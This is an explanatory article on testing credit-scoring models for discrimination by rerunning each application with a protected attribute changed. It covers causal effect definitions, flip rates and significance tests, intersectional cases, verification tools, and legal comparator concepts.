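# Paired do-intervention tests for discrimination in credit decisions: what they assume about data coverage and what they can show

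## Credit models, protected attributes and the language of causation

A paired do-intervention test checks a credit model for discrimination. The tester runs the model twice on one application, first as the lender recorded it and then with a protected attribute, such as the applicant's sex or race, replaced by a chosen reference value. Everything else in the application stays the same. If the decision changes, the attribute caused the change. The test follows the logic of an older practice in which pairs of people with matching finances visit the same lender. The term "do-intervention" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for cause and effect.

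### How a credit model reaches a decision

Lenders use credit models to sort applicants into good and bad risks. A model takes features from the application, such as income and existing debts, and returns a score, often the estimated probability that the applicant will default. The lender compares the score with a cutoff and approves or refuses the application. A model that produces a yes-or-no result like this is called a classifier.

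The formula comes from past loans. Each record joins a borrower's features to what happened afterwards, repayment or default, and a fitting procedure searches for the weights under which the predicted probabilities best match those outcomes. With logistic regression, a standard method, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented, and income and debts are in thousands of dollars):

z = −1.2 − 0.04 × income + 0.06 × debts + 0.3 × A

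probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A stands for the protected attribute, coded 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A woman with an income of $48,000 and debts of $12,000 gets z = −2.1, which corresponds to a default probability of 10.9%. A man with the same income and debts gets z = −2.4, or 8.3%. If the cutoff is 10%, the lender refuses her and approves him.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If women among the past borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than men with equal incomes and debts, for whatever reason, the fitting procedure turns that difference into a weight on A. When human lenders do something similar, economists call it statistical discrimination. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) explain in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* that a lender who cannot see an applicant's true creditworthiness may rely instead on the average record of the applicant's group.

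Past loans are also an incomplete record, because a lender finds out whether someone defaults only if it grants the loan. Hurlin and colleagues discuss this problem as "selective labels". If loan officers turned away most applicants from one group, the training data contain few outcomes for that group, and only for the applicants the officers approved. A developer can instead train the model on past approvals and refusals, which exist for everyone who applied, but the model then learns to copy the officers' decisions, including any bias in them.

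### Two legal meanings of discrimination

Protected attributes are characteristics on which the law restricts differences in treatment. In US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race or color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, among others. The Fair Housing Act adds familial status and disability for home loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), a chapter of its manual for bank examiners, gives both lists and defines the two main legal concepts.

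Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected attribute, whether or not the lender bears anyone ill will. The FDIC gives the example of a credit card with a limit of up to $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for applicants over 30.

Disparate impact concerns rules that apply equally to everybody. Suppose a lender makes no home loans under $60,000, and this minimum disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of the houses where they live. That disparity alone does not prove a violation. The lender can defend the rule as a business necessity, but the necessity must be real rather than speculative. Even then, the rule may be unlawful if another would serve the same purpose with a less discriminatory effect. Two US regulators have stopped applying the concept. The FDIC deleted it from its exam manual, according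 to ICBA's *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* (2025), and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave it up under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

A paired test bears much more directly on disparate treatment. Overwriting an applicant's race in the $60,000 lender's files would not change the lender's decision, because the rule depends only on loan size.

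### Matched testers

Few lenders publish different credit limits for different groups, so examiners usually have to compare cases. In another of the FDIC's examples, two couples apply for car loans, and the lender finds adverse information in both credit reports. The lender discusses it with the non-minority couple, learns that the entry is wrong and grants the loan. It rejects the minority couple without discussing the report with them.

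Two real applicants rarely differ in only one relevant characteristic, so investigators create a pair of testers who do, send the two testers separately to the same lender and record what happens. The practice is decades old and still in use. The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) covers 50 such tests at bank branches in 2023, in which Black testers received less encouragement to apply than white testers.

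For mortgages, Turner, Freiberg and colleagues (2002), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, reported about 250 paired tests at lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago. Each tester posed as a first-time buyer and asked how large a loan, and how expensive a house, he or she could afford. The researchers gave the two members of a pair nearly identical incomes, debts, savings and credit histories, and always made the Black or Hispanic tester slightly better qualified. Equal treatment should therefore have produced about the same quote for both, or a little more for the minority tester. The researchers counted a tester as favored only if the quote beat the partner's by at least 5%. Where both testers came away with a figure, the maximum loan amounts compared like this:

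| Pairs | White or Anglo tester favored | Minority tester favored | Average quote, white or Anglo | Average quote, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, Los Angeles | 32.6% | 26.1% | $262,438 | $266,484 |
| Black/white, Chicago | 26.9% | 17.3% | $182,730 | $183,122 |
| Hispanic/Anglo, Los Angeles | 42.9% | 32.7% | $271,570 | $266,172 |
| Hispanic/Anglo, Chicago | 51.9% | 19.2% | $190,193 | $180,301 |

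Only the last row shows a statistically significant pattern. Loan officers in Chicago quoted Anglo testers nearly $10,000 more on average than their Hispanic partners. Loan quotes did not differ systematically between Black and white testers in either city, although officers in both cities gave white testers more advice on how to qualify.

In the third row, for Los Angeles, the quotes to Hispanic and Anglo testers differed by 5% or more in about three-quarters of the pairs, but neither group was favoured significantly more often. Much of that difference is presumably noise, because the two testers came on different days, usually one to five days apart, and in about half of all the tests they met different loan officers. The change of officer does not explain the patterns of unequal treatment, which were much the same when both testers met the same officer. With this much scatter, a single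 pair proves little, and evidence of discrimination has to come from an imbalance across many pairs.

Unlike noise, a consistent difference between the testers would not average out. In *Detecting Discrimination*, the economist James Heckman (1998) raised this objection to similar studies of hiring, arguing that they depend on the unverified assumption that qualities the designers cannot observe have the same distribution in each group. If the distributions differ, an audit can find discrimination where none exists or hide it where it does.

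One response is to run paired tests by email, without human testers. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, sent pairs of emails to mortgage loan originators, the licensed salespeople who help customers apply, and signaled race through the sender's name. On net, 1.8% of the originators answered the white client and ignored the African American one. An African American name lowered the chance of a reply about as much as a credit score 71 points lower. Even these pairs were inexact, because the researchers varied the greeting and phrasing to avoid detection. A name can also suggest more than race, so they dropped most names of Muslim or Jewish origin from their list.

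Identical wording would still have left a problem that Neumark (2010) describes in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. The groups may differ in how widely their unmentioned qualities vary. If the qualifications on paper fall below the required standard, the group with the wider spread has more members who would meet it anyway, and a decision-maker may favor that group even when the paperwork is identical.

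These problems do not arise with a credit model, because its output depends only on the fields in the file. The result cannot vary with the loan officer, the memory of an earlier visit or the applicant's manner. The tester copies the row, changes one entry and runs the program again. Unless the program has a random element, any difference between the two outputs comes from that entry, so a single pair is enough to show whether the change affects the output for that file.

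The added precision comes with a narrower scope. Much of the unequal treatment that Turner and colleagues documented, such as the more limited advice given to Black testers, happened in conversation before anyone had filed an application, so rerunning a scoring model would not detect it.

### Observing an attribute and setting it

Lending records contain many gaps between groups, and a gap can arise in several ways. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate this with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were admitted at a higher rate than women. Sex might have influenced the admission decision directly. It might also have influenced the decision indirectly, through the department a student applied to. Most people would judge these two explanations very differently, but we cannot distinguish them using only the overall gap in admission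 rates, however many applicants it covers.

A causal graph keeps such explanations separate. It has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a loan, four nodes will do: A, income, debts and the decision. Arrows may run from A to income, since pay differs between groups, and from A to debts. Income affects debts. All three may affect the decision. Each node apart from A then has an equation that lists what feeds into it:

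income = f₁(A, U₁)

debts = f₂(A, income, U₂)

decision = f₃(A, income, debts)

U₁ and U₂ stand for all the other, unrecorded factors that shape a person's income and debts. If a model makes the decision, f₃ is that model, and the lender can run it at will. An analyst can only estimate f₁ and f₂, which summarize labor markets and family histories.

Observing that A = a means picking out the people in the records who have that value. To set A to a, which Pearl writes do(A = a), the analyst replaces the equation that normally determines A with the fixed value, leaves the other equations alone and works out what follows (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024, *Mutatis Mutandis*).

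Observing A and intervening on it can give different answers when an unrecorded factor is linked to both A and the decision. Suppose A is marital status and a lender ignores it. The lender approves 90% of applicants with long careers and 50% of those with short ones, because long careers bring higher incomes. Among 100 married applicants, 80 have long careers, and among 100 unmarried applicants, only 30 do. The lender therefore approves 82 of the married applicants and 62 of the unmarried ones, so someone who only observes A sees a 20-point advantage for married applicants.

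If we set A instead of observing it, and assume that marriage itself changes neither careers nor incomes, the same 200 people keep their careers, 110 long and 90 short. The lender approves 144 of them, or 72%, under both do(A = married) and do(A = unmarried). The observed advantage came from career length, which was correlated with marriage. In the original four-node graph, which has no such factor behind A, observing and setting A would give the same approval rates. An analyst cannot tell from lending records alone which situation applies.

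Setting A in the whole graph also changes income or debts if an arrow leads from A to them. In the paired test, the tester sets A in the file and holds income and debts at their recorded values, so only the direct arrow from A to f₃ remains. For the woman with $48,000, changing A from 1 to 0 while keeping her recorded income, rather than using what she would have earned as a man, turns a refusal into an approval.

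### Three separate questions

People use the word "discrimination" for the answers to at least three questions, and these need different evidence.

- Does this fixed model respond to A? This concerns f₃ alone. Anyone with access to the model can find out for a given file by running it twice, and needs no record of past loans to do so.

- Did the lending process behind the records discriminate? This concerns the officers and rules that produced the historical decisions. Nobody can run those again with one entry changed. The analyst has to compare different people from different groups who looked alike on paper, and to assume that nothing unrecorded explains the gap between them.

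- Would the lender have treated this applicant differently had they belonged to another group? Alvarez and Ruggieri see a question of this form behind any discrimination claim. On one reading, only the entry for A changes and the applicant's finances stay put. On another, the finances would have been different too. The analyst must then infer the applicant's own U₁ and U₂ from the file, set A to the other value and recompute income, debts and decision in turn. For the woman with $48,000, that takes an estimate of what she would have earned and owed as a man, and her application contains neither figure.

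## How the paired test is run and scored

A credit model is a function f that takes an applicant's protected attribute a and other features x and returns a decision. The paired test compares f(x, a), the decision on the recorded file, with f(x, a₀), the decision when the attribute is set to a reference value a₀. If the two decisions differ, the pair is a flip. Since x stays the same, a flip is a direct effect of the protected attribute on the decision for that file.

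The procedure has six steps.

1. The tester chooses the applications. They might be all of last year's files, a random sample of them, or artificial files generated by a computer.
2. The tester chooses a₀. For sex, this is usually "male".
3. The tester copies each file and changes A to a₀ in the copy.
4. The tester runs the same version of the model, with the same cutoff, on the original and the copy.
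5. For each pair, the tester records whether the decision flipped and in which direction.
6. The tester also records both scores, because many changes in score are too small or too far from the cutoff to change a decision.

If a refusal becomes an approval at a₀, the recorded attribute caused the refusal, while a change from approval to refusal means the attribute was helping the applicant.

The invented logistic model from the previous section shows why the scores matter. Its weight of 0.3 on A raises z by 0.3 for every woman, but with the cutoff at 10%, changing sex to male flips the decision only for women with a predicted default probability between 10% and 13%. A woman at 26.9% falls to 21.4%, and the lender refuses her either way. The flip rate therefore depends on how many applicants are close to the cutoff, so the same formula can produce many flips at one lender and few at another.

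### From the twin test to Themis

Computer scientists discussed this comparison before they had tools to run it at scale. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) described a "twin test", in which identical twins who differ only in gender should receive identical predictions. Žliobaitė called this condition necessary but not sufficient, because banks that refused loans to whole neighborhoods could treat such twins alike and still do more harm to non-white applicants. *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects* (Shingaki and Kuroki, 2024) connects the twin test with an older US employment case, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel (1996). The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

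*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses this comparison to define a causal discrimination score and presents Themis, a program that estimates it. The score is the share of inputs for which some other value of the protected attribute, with everything else fixed, would change the output. Themis generates a random input, runs the software on it and then tries the other values of the attribute until the output changes or no values remain. It repeats this with new inputs until the margin of error is small enough. The margin is z* × √(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the share of inputs so far for which the output changed, r is the number of inputs and z* depends on the chosen confidence level (1.96 for 95%).

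Comparing approval rates can miss discrimination that this score detects. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a lender that approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another group who have the most savings. The approval rates are equal, although the lender applies a different rule to each group. They also tested models that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. One model, designed to avoid gender discrimination, gave men and women favorable predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, yet changing gender alone flipped the prediction for 11.27% of inputs.

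They also used Themis to test eight models trained on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The scores for gender ranged from below 0.01% to 3.98%, with 2.41% for logistic regression. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, fitted a logistic regression to the same dataset, switched the gender of each applicant in the test set, and found that 8.8% of the decisions changed. The two models had different training samples, which may explain part of the gap, but the test inputs also differed. Themis generates inputs at random from a list of permitted values, whereas Verma and Rubin used real applicants, so a flip rate means little unless the tester states which inputs it covers. When Verma and Rubin trained their model without gender, no decision changed, and none could have, because the model no longer used that field.

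### Choosing the reference value

An applicant who already has the value a₀ gives the test no information, because the copy is identical to the original. With a₀ set to "male", the result describes women only. To learn about men, the tester has to rerun their files with a₀ set to "female". In the invented model, men with a predicted default probability between 7.6% and 10% would then lose their approvals. The number of such men depends on men's incomes and debts, so the flip rate for men may differ from the rate for women.

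With more than two groups, a single reference value can also hide differences. Suppose a lender records three ethnic groups, and the tester takes the first as the reference, a₀, assuming it receives the best treatment. The lender refuses an applicant from the second group both as recorded and at a₀, so there is no flip. If the lender would have approved the same applicant as a member of the third group, the assumption is wrong, at least for these finances, but the tester cannot learn this from this file.

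Themis would count this applicant because it tries every value. That makes its score the safer choice when nobody knows which group the model favors. But the score is a single percentage that combines flips in both directions and between every pair of groups, so it does not show which group is worse off. Žliobaitė points out that discrimination requires one outcome to be better than another. To find out which group receives the worse outcome, a tester needs a fixed point of comparison. A tester can catch every flip and also compare groups by running every value for every applicant and keeping the full table of outputs. This takes little computation when the attribute has few values.

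Age has no obvious reference value. When Verma and Rubin changed applicants' ages by five years and kept everything else in their files the same, the predicted probability of good credit changed by 0.02 on average. A change of 25 years moved it by 0.3. A tester who sets everyone's age to 40 will therefore get a different flip rate from one who sets it to 60, and neither rate measures the effect of age in general.

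Some testers remove the attribute or replace it with noise instead of switching it to another group's value. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as common. The second file then belongs to no group, so a changed decision shows that the model handles a missing or meaningless entry differently from the recorded one. This is weaker evidence about how the model would handle a man's application compared with a woman's.

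### Counting flips and generalizing from them

Suppose a lender tests 1,000 applications with a₀ set to "male", and 200 of them come from women. The other 800 already have that value, so their decisions cannot flip. The women's results (also invented) are as follows.

| Women's files | Approved at a₀ | Refused at a₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as recorded | 116 | 4 |
| Refused as recorded | 14 | 66 |

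Eighteen of the 200 decisions flip, a rate of 9%. Approvals rise from 120 to 130, so the net effect is 5 percentage points in favor of the reference value. The tester should report both the flip rate and the net effect, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the latter. With nine flips each way, the net effect would be zero even though the model's decisions on 18 women depended on their sex.

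A logistic regression with one fixed weight on sex could not have produced these mixed directions, because that weight would push every woman's score the same way. In this model, the effect of sex must depend on an applicant's finances, as it can in models built from decision trees.

The figures have no sampling error for these 200 files, because a deterministic model would produce the same 18 flips every time, though a language model might not.

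Sampling error arises when the tester generalizes to other applicants. The usual formulas for it assume that the 200 women are a random sample of the women the lender cares about. Under that assumption, the formula that Themis uses gives a margin of error of about 4 points around the 9% flip rate, at 95% confidence.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, can separately test whether the flips lean in one direction among women in general. It ignores the 182 pairs that did not flip. If helpful and harmful flips were equally common in the wider population, each of the 18 flips would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048/262,144, or about 1.5%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.031, so a lean this strong would be unusual under that assumption. A larger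 p-value would not have shown that the model ignores sex, because the 18 flips already prove that it doesn't.

Now suppose none of the 200 women's decisions had flipped. The margin-of-error formula would not work, because it gives a margin of zero when p is zero. The tester can instead find an upper bound on the true flip rate q. The chance of no flips in 200 random pairs is (1 − q)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1.5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. For a lender with 10,000 female applicants a year, the result is still consistent with about 150 flips a year. Using all 1,000 files would give a bound of 0.3%, which is too low because 800 of them could not have flipped.

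Fu and colleagues instead compare the distribution of outputs before and after an intervention, do(a → a′), that leaves the other attributes unchanged. The model passes if the distance between the two distributions is below a tolerance the tester sets in advance. They argue that requiring identical distributions is too strict, giving the example of a system that rates photos of men at 73% and similar photos of women at 73.5%. A tolerance makes sense for small changes in score, but the method has a serious weakness for loan decisions because comparing distributions discards the pairing. If nine women gained approval and nine others lost it, the two distributions would be identical and the model would pass.

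### Two protected attributes at once

A model can also pass a test on race and a test on sex and then fail when the tester changes both. Suppose a model returns these decisions for applicants with one particular set of finances:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| White | Approved | Refused |
| Black | Refused | Refused |

A Black woman with these finances gets a refusal. She still gets a refusal if the tester changes only her race or only her sex, but she gets an approval if the tester changes both.

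The separate tests would reveal the problem if the sample contained a white woman or a Black man with the same finances, because changing one attribute in either file would change the decision. A model that passes both separate tests on every possible file must also pass the combined test. The tester can get from any combination of attributes to any other by changing one at a time, and if no single change alters a decision, no series of changes does either. But no lender's sample contains every possible file. An extra run with all the protected attributes at their reference values would have revealed the problem using only the Black woman's file.

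Averages can hide combined effects in another way. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, construct a training set of 680 records with two protected attributes, each with two values. The favorable outcome occurs in 90% of records for two of the four combinations and 75% for the other two. When the records are grouped by either attribute alone, the rate is 79% for both values. A system trained on these records with only one of the attributes has no difference to learn. A paired test on files that include both attributes would reveal the 15-point gap even if the tester changed only one of them.

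A high causal discrimination score for a combination of attributes can come almost entirely from one of them. Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding an attribute to the set under test can never lower the score, because Themis then has more alternatives to try on each input. In their most extreme case, changing race alone flipped 0.05% of a census model's predictions, and changing race and country of birth together flipped 98.1%. If race almost never matters to the model, changing it along with country adds little, so country alone must explain nearly the whole score, even though it is missing from their list of attributes that scored 5% or more. A tester can isolate a combined effect by counting the applicants whose decision flips only when both attributes change.

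### Pairs that could not exist

Some files become contradictory when the tester changes one entry. Census records, for example, list a person's sex and a family relationship such as "husband" or "wife". If the tester changes a husband's sex to female and nothing else, the model receives a combination that may never have appeared in its training data. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, therefore change "husband" to "wife" at the same time. This is reasonable when two fields record the same fact, and the tester can treat both as part of A. If no sensible correction exists, the tester can leave the pair out and report how many pairs were dropped.

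German Credit has the opposite problem, because it stores sex and marital status in one field. The field has separate categories for single, married and divorced men, but only one for married and divorced women together. It also has a category for single women, but none of the 1,000 applicants is in it, so Verma and Rubin limited their comparison to married and divorced people.

Even then, a woman's file has two possible male versions. With the reported weights, recoding her as a married man raises her log-odds of good credit (the scale on which z is measured) by 0.04, while recoding her as a divorced man lowers them by 0.06. Whether being female appears to hurt or help therefore depends on the category chosen. Neither change can move a predicted probability by more than 1.5 percentage points. For 8.8% of decisions to flip, either many applicants must have been very close to the cutoff or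 the test must have used a different recoding. A record of the score changes would show which explanation is correct.

Corrections can also go beyond removing contradictions. Akash and colleagues update any feature that depends on the protected attribute. One of their examples is a small hiring program that reads only an applicant's college rank and years of experience. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds five places to the rank, which makes it worse. They generated 30,000 applicants, changed each one's ethnicity and adjusted the rank to match. The hiring decision flipped in 2,250 pairs, or 7.5%. If they had held college rank fixed, as the paired test requires, no decisions would have flipped, because the program never reads ethnicity. The 7.5% reflects a total effect, which includes ethnicity's effect on college rank before anyone applies. A tester who adjusts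 other fields should always list them, because a reader cannot otherwise tell which effect the flip rate measures.

Their method can also show where the flips are. Their tool, Remi, labels each pair as a match or a flip and trains a decision tree to predict the label. For the hiring program, it produced 97 rules that covered 98% of the flips. One rule picked out applicants with a college rank between about 14.6 and 17.3 and between 12 and 14.8 years of experience, a narrow band that contained 301 of the 2,250 flips. A rule like this would be more useful to a lender than the overall flip rate because it identifies the kinds of application that need a second look.

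### Searching for flips and proving their absence

Random sampling works well for estimating how common flips are, but it rarely finds rare ones. If one file in 100,000 flips, a tester who runs 1,000 random pairs has about a 1% chance of finding any.

Directed search uses the model's earlier outputs to improve the odds of finding a flip. Akash and colleagues describe several such tools. AFT trains decision trees to imitate the model and uses their branches to guess where flips might occur. ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the most promising inputs, and LIMI searches for flips among realistic inputs. Because these tools search where flips are likely, the share of flips among the files they try can't be used to estimate the share among applicants. Nor does finding no flips prove anything about the files they did not try.

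Formal verification aims to prove that no flip exists anywhere in a defined range of inputs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) calls this global fairness, as opposed to local fairness around particular inputs, and notes that proving something about a model does not make the model fairer. In the invented logistic model, changing A moves z by 0.3 for everyone, so flips exist if the permitted incomes and debts can give a woman a default probability between 10% and 13%. If A's weight were zero, there could be no flips.

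Neural networks are much harder to check, because changing A does not shift their output by a fixed amount and there are too many possible inputs to test one by one. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) divides the input range into parts, removes the neurons that stay inactive within each part, and uses an automated logic solver to look for a proof or a counterexample. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) replaces the solver with a faster method, which calculates the range of outputs the network could give to all the women in a region of inputs, and the range for all the men. If both ranges lie entirely on the same side of the cutoff, no pair in that region can flip. If they lie entirely on opposite sides, every pair flips. Otherwise, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

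In a toy hiring example from Kim and colleagues, applicants have an interview score from 1 to 5, a gender, and between 0 and 5 years of experience. This makes 30 possible pairs of a man and a woman with the same score and experience. The first calculation covers all 30 pairs and is inconclusive. The method then splits the pairs by interview score and certifies the 12 with scores of 4 or 5. After a further split, it certifies the six with a score of 3. The remaining pairs include a real flip, in which a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets a positive result and the matching man gets a negative one. On networks trained on German Credit and three other datasets, this method often finished within seconds, while Fairify often ran for 30 minutes and certified little or nothing.

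In a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each tree splits applicants at fixed thresholds. The model therefore divides the input space into a finite number of boxes and gives everyone in a box the same score. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) describes a loan model whose three trees have three, four and two end points, which gives at most 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 boxes. One box contains everyone with an income from 300 to just under 600, an age below 50 and one of the first two race codes. A program can find every flip by comparing boxes that differ in race, without trying individual applicants.

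The number of boxes grows quickly as trees are added. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* that finding even one flip is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Both groups nonetheless measure how widespread the flips are. Zhao and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the share of inputs that flip, so a tester who stops the program early still has a valid range. Naik and colleagues estimate the number of affected regions to within a guaranteed margin of error, and they tested their method on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees.

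These tools can define a flip differently from the paired test. Zhao and colleagues can allow the two applicants to differ slightly in income or other features. Two nearly identical people on either side of a cutoff would then always count as a violation, so the method can ignore decisions the model makes with low confidence. A lender that used this setting could miss the flips that matter most, because a modest weight on sex changes decisions mainly near the cutoff.

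The share of possible inputs that flip can differ greatly from the share of real applicants who do. Even if a proof showed that 99% of possible inputs never flip, 20% of real applicants could still flip if enough of their files fell in the remaining 1%. A solver might also report a flip for an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The tester can exclude such cases by restricting the permitted inputs before the program starts, and Naik and colleagues mention an earlier verifier that looks for flips close to the real data. But Galhotra and colleagues warn that restricting the inputs to realistic ones can hide discrimination, so a lender has reason to report both the result for its own applicants and the result for the full range of inputs.

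## What is held fixed, and what the comparison means

Holding an applicant's other features fixed leaves out one way sex can affect a loan decision. A woman may earn less than she would have earned as a man, and a lender may reject her because of it. Whether a test should count this depends on which effect of sex the tester wants to measure.

### Direct, natural and total effects

Write X(a) for the other features an applicant would have had if the protected attribute had been a all along, and count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. For an applicant whose recorded value is a, analysts distinguish three effects of changing it to a₀:

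controlled direct effect at x = f(x, a₀) − f(x, a)

natural direct effect = f(X(a), a₀) − f(X(a), a)

total effect = f(X(a₀), a₀) − f(X(a), a)

The controlled direct effect holds the other features at a value x that the analyst picks. The natural direct effect leaves them as they are for this applicant. The total effect lets them change along with A.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) illustrates the two direct effects with the Berkeley admissions case, in which 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The controlled direct effect compares admissions if everyone had to apply to the mathematics department and report "male" on the form with admissions if everyone had to apply there and report "female". For the natural direct effect, applicants choose their own departments and only the sex on the form varies. Neither comparison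 includes the influence of sex on the choice of department, which the total effect includes.

Analysts usually report averages over many people. If Y is the decision and E denotes an average, the average controlled direct effect is E[Y | do(A = a₀, X = x)] − E[Y | do(A = a, X = x)], and the average total effect is E[Y | do(A = a₀)] − E[Y | do(A = a)]. The natural direct effect is harder to write this way because it combines a decision made under a₀ with the features a person would have under a.

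The paired test computes f(x, a₀) − f(x, a), with x copied from the applicant's own file. Since x is X(a), the controlled and natural direct effects are equal for a real applicant. Averaging this difference over the women in a sample gives the natural direct effect among women. With artificial files, such as those Themis generates at random, x may not be anyone's X(a), so only the controlled direct effect is meaningful.

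### A refusal that the paired test does not detect

Suppose a model approves applicants who score at least 100. The score is twice the applicant's income in thousands of dollars, and the model does not use sex. A woman earning $46,000 scores 92 whichever sex the tester enters, and the lender refuses her. Suppose also that she would have earned $52,000 as a man. Her score would then have been 104, and the lender would have approved her.

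A second version of the model adds 5 points for men. The two versions treat the possible files as follows.

| File | Sex not used | 5 points added for men |
|---|---|---|
| Woman earning $46,000 (as recorded) | 92, refused | 92, refused |
| Man earning $46,000 | 92, refused | 97, refused |
| Man earning $52,000 | 104, approved | 109, approved |
| Woman earning $52,000 | 104, approved | 104, approved |

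The paired test changes only the sex in her file, so the decision does not change in either version. In both versions, though, the total effect of her sex is that she is refused.

The scores still distinguish the two models. In the second version, changing her sex alone raises her score by 5 points, and changing her income as well raises it by 17 in total, so 12 points come from income. The 5 points change the decision only for women earning from $47,500 to just under $50,000.

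Scores can be divided like this because the formula only adds things up, but decisions may not divide the same way. Suppose she would have earned $49,000 as a man. The second version would then give her 97 points with only her sex changed, 98 with only her income changed, and 103 with both changed. She would get the loan only if both were changed, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the refusal is due to each.

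The weak point in any total effect is the estimated income, here $52,000. In the first version, she gets the loan only if being a man would have raised her income by at least $4,000. The form of the estimate also matters, because an analyst could reach $52,000 by adding $6,000 to her income or by multiplying it by about 1.13. For a woman earning $44,000, adding $6,000 gives $50,000 and an approval, while multiplying gives about $49,700 and a refusal. An analyst cannot tell from the lender's records which method is right for her.

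### Changing an entry and changing a person

The expression do(A = a₀) is ambiguous until we say whether A is the applicant's sex or the entry for sex that the program receives.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use different symbols for a person's true features and for the inputs that someone feeds into an algorithm. The two normally agree, because the inputs are copies of the features. An intervention on an input breaks that link. The person stays as they were, the remaining inputs stay as they were, and the program receives a different value in one place. For the sex entry, their result becomes:

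E[Y | do(A = a₀)] = E[f(X, a₀)]

The right-hand side is the average output when the tester enters a₀ in every file and leaves the rest alone. Janzing and colleagues note that to compute it, we only need to know that the inputs cause the output, not how sex affects pay. If A meant the applicant's own sex, the same left-hand side would require incomes to change, as in the total effect. Two analysts can therefore both write do(A = male) about the woman earning $46,000 and disagree about whether she gets the loan.

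Their paper is about a different task, attributing a model's output to its inputs, but one of its examples shows what goes wrong if we observe an input instead of setting it. A program has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. A method that computes the expected output given the observed value of the second input attributes half the result to that input, although the program doesn't use it. A method that sets the second input attributes none of the result to it.

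### Which effects should count as unfair

*Counterfactual Fairness*, by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), builds a definition of fairness on the person rather than the entry. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant, every outcome y and every other value a′ of the attribute:

P(Y_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U stands for the unrecorded factors behind the applicant's circumstances, and the analyst infers U from the file. The chance of each decision must stay the same when the attribute changes along with every feature that depends on it.

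The model that ignores sex fails this standard for the woman earning $46,000. If the effect of sex on pay were $6,000, a lender could meet the standard by adding that amount to every woman's income before scoring. She would then score 104, as she would have as a man earning $52,000. But this model now uses sex, and it fails the paired test. Changing her entry to "male" removes the adjustment and lowers her score to 92, so her approval becomes a refusal. When sex affects a feature that the model relies on, removing the total effect generally means introducing a direct effect in the opposite direction. A lender therefore has to decide which effect to eliminate. The adjustment also treats applicants differently because of their sex, which disparate-treatment law restricts.

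*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, by Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues (2017), offers definitions between these extremes. An analyst first labels a feature as "resolving" if the attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Unresolved discrimination exists if some causal path runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving feature. If we accept income as resolving, the model that ignores sex has no unresolved discrimination, but the model that gives men 5 points does. If we don't, both models have it. The paired test in effect treats every other feature in the file as resolving, even if no one has considered whether it should be.

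Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by intervening on the proxy instead of the protected attribute. For a proxy P, such as a postcode that stands in for race, a model avoids it if setting P to any value gives the same distribution of decisions:

P(Y | do(P = p)) = P(Y | do(P = p′))

A tester can check the model's direct response to a postcode by running a paired test on that field. This avoids the question of what it would mean to change an applicant's race, but the tester still has to decide which fields are proxies.

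### Two comparators for one applicant

Discrimination law often frames the same choice as the search for a comparator, a real or hypothetical person whose treatment shows how the complainant should have been treated. Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish two kinds. A ceteris paribus ("all else equal") comparator belongs to the other group and has nearly the same features as the complainant. A mutatis mutandis ("with the necessary changes") comparator has nearly the features the complainant would have had as a member of the other group. If the attribute does not influence the features, the two kinds of comparator are the same.

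Alvarez and Ruggieri give the example of Clara, a researcher whose university refuses her tenure because she has published only 12 papers. The university also refused Mike, who has 12 papers, but gave tenure to Vincent, who has 18. If Clara is a mother and motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent may be the better comparator. They think an all-else-equal comparison, such as the one with Mike, can still help uncover direct discrimination and may sometimes be the only one available.

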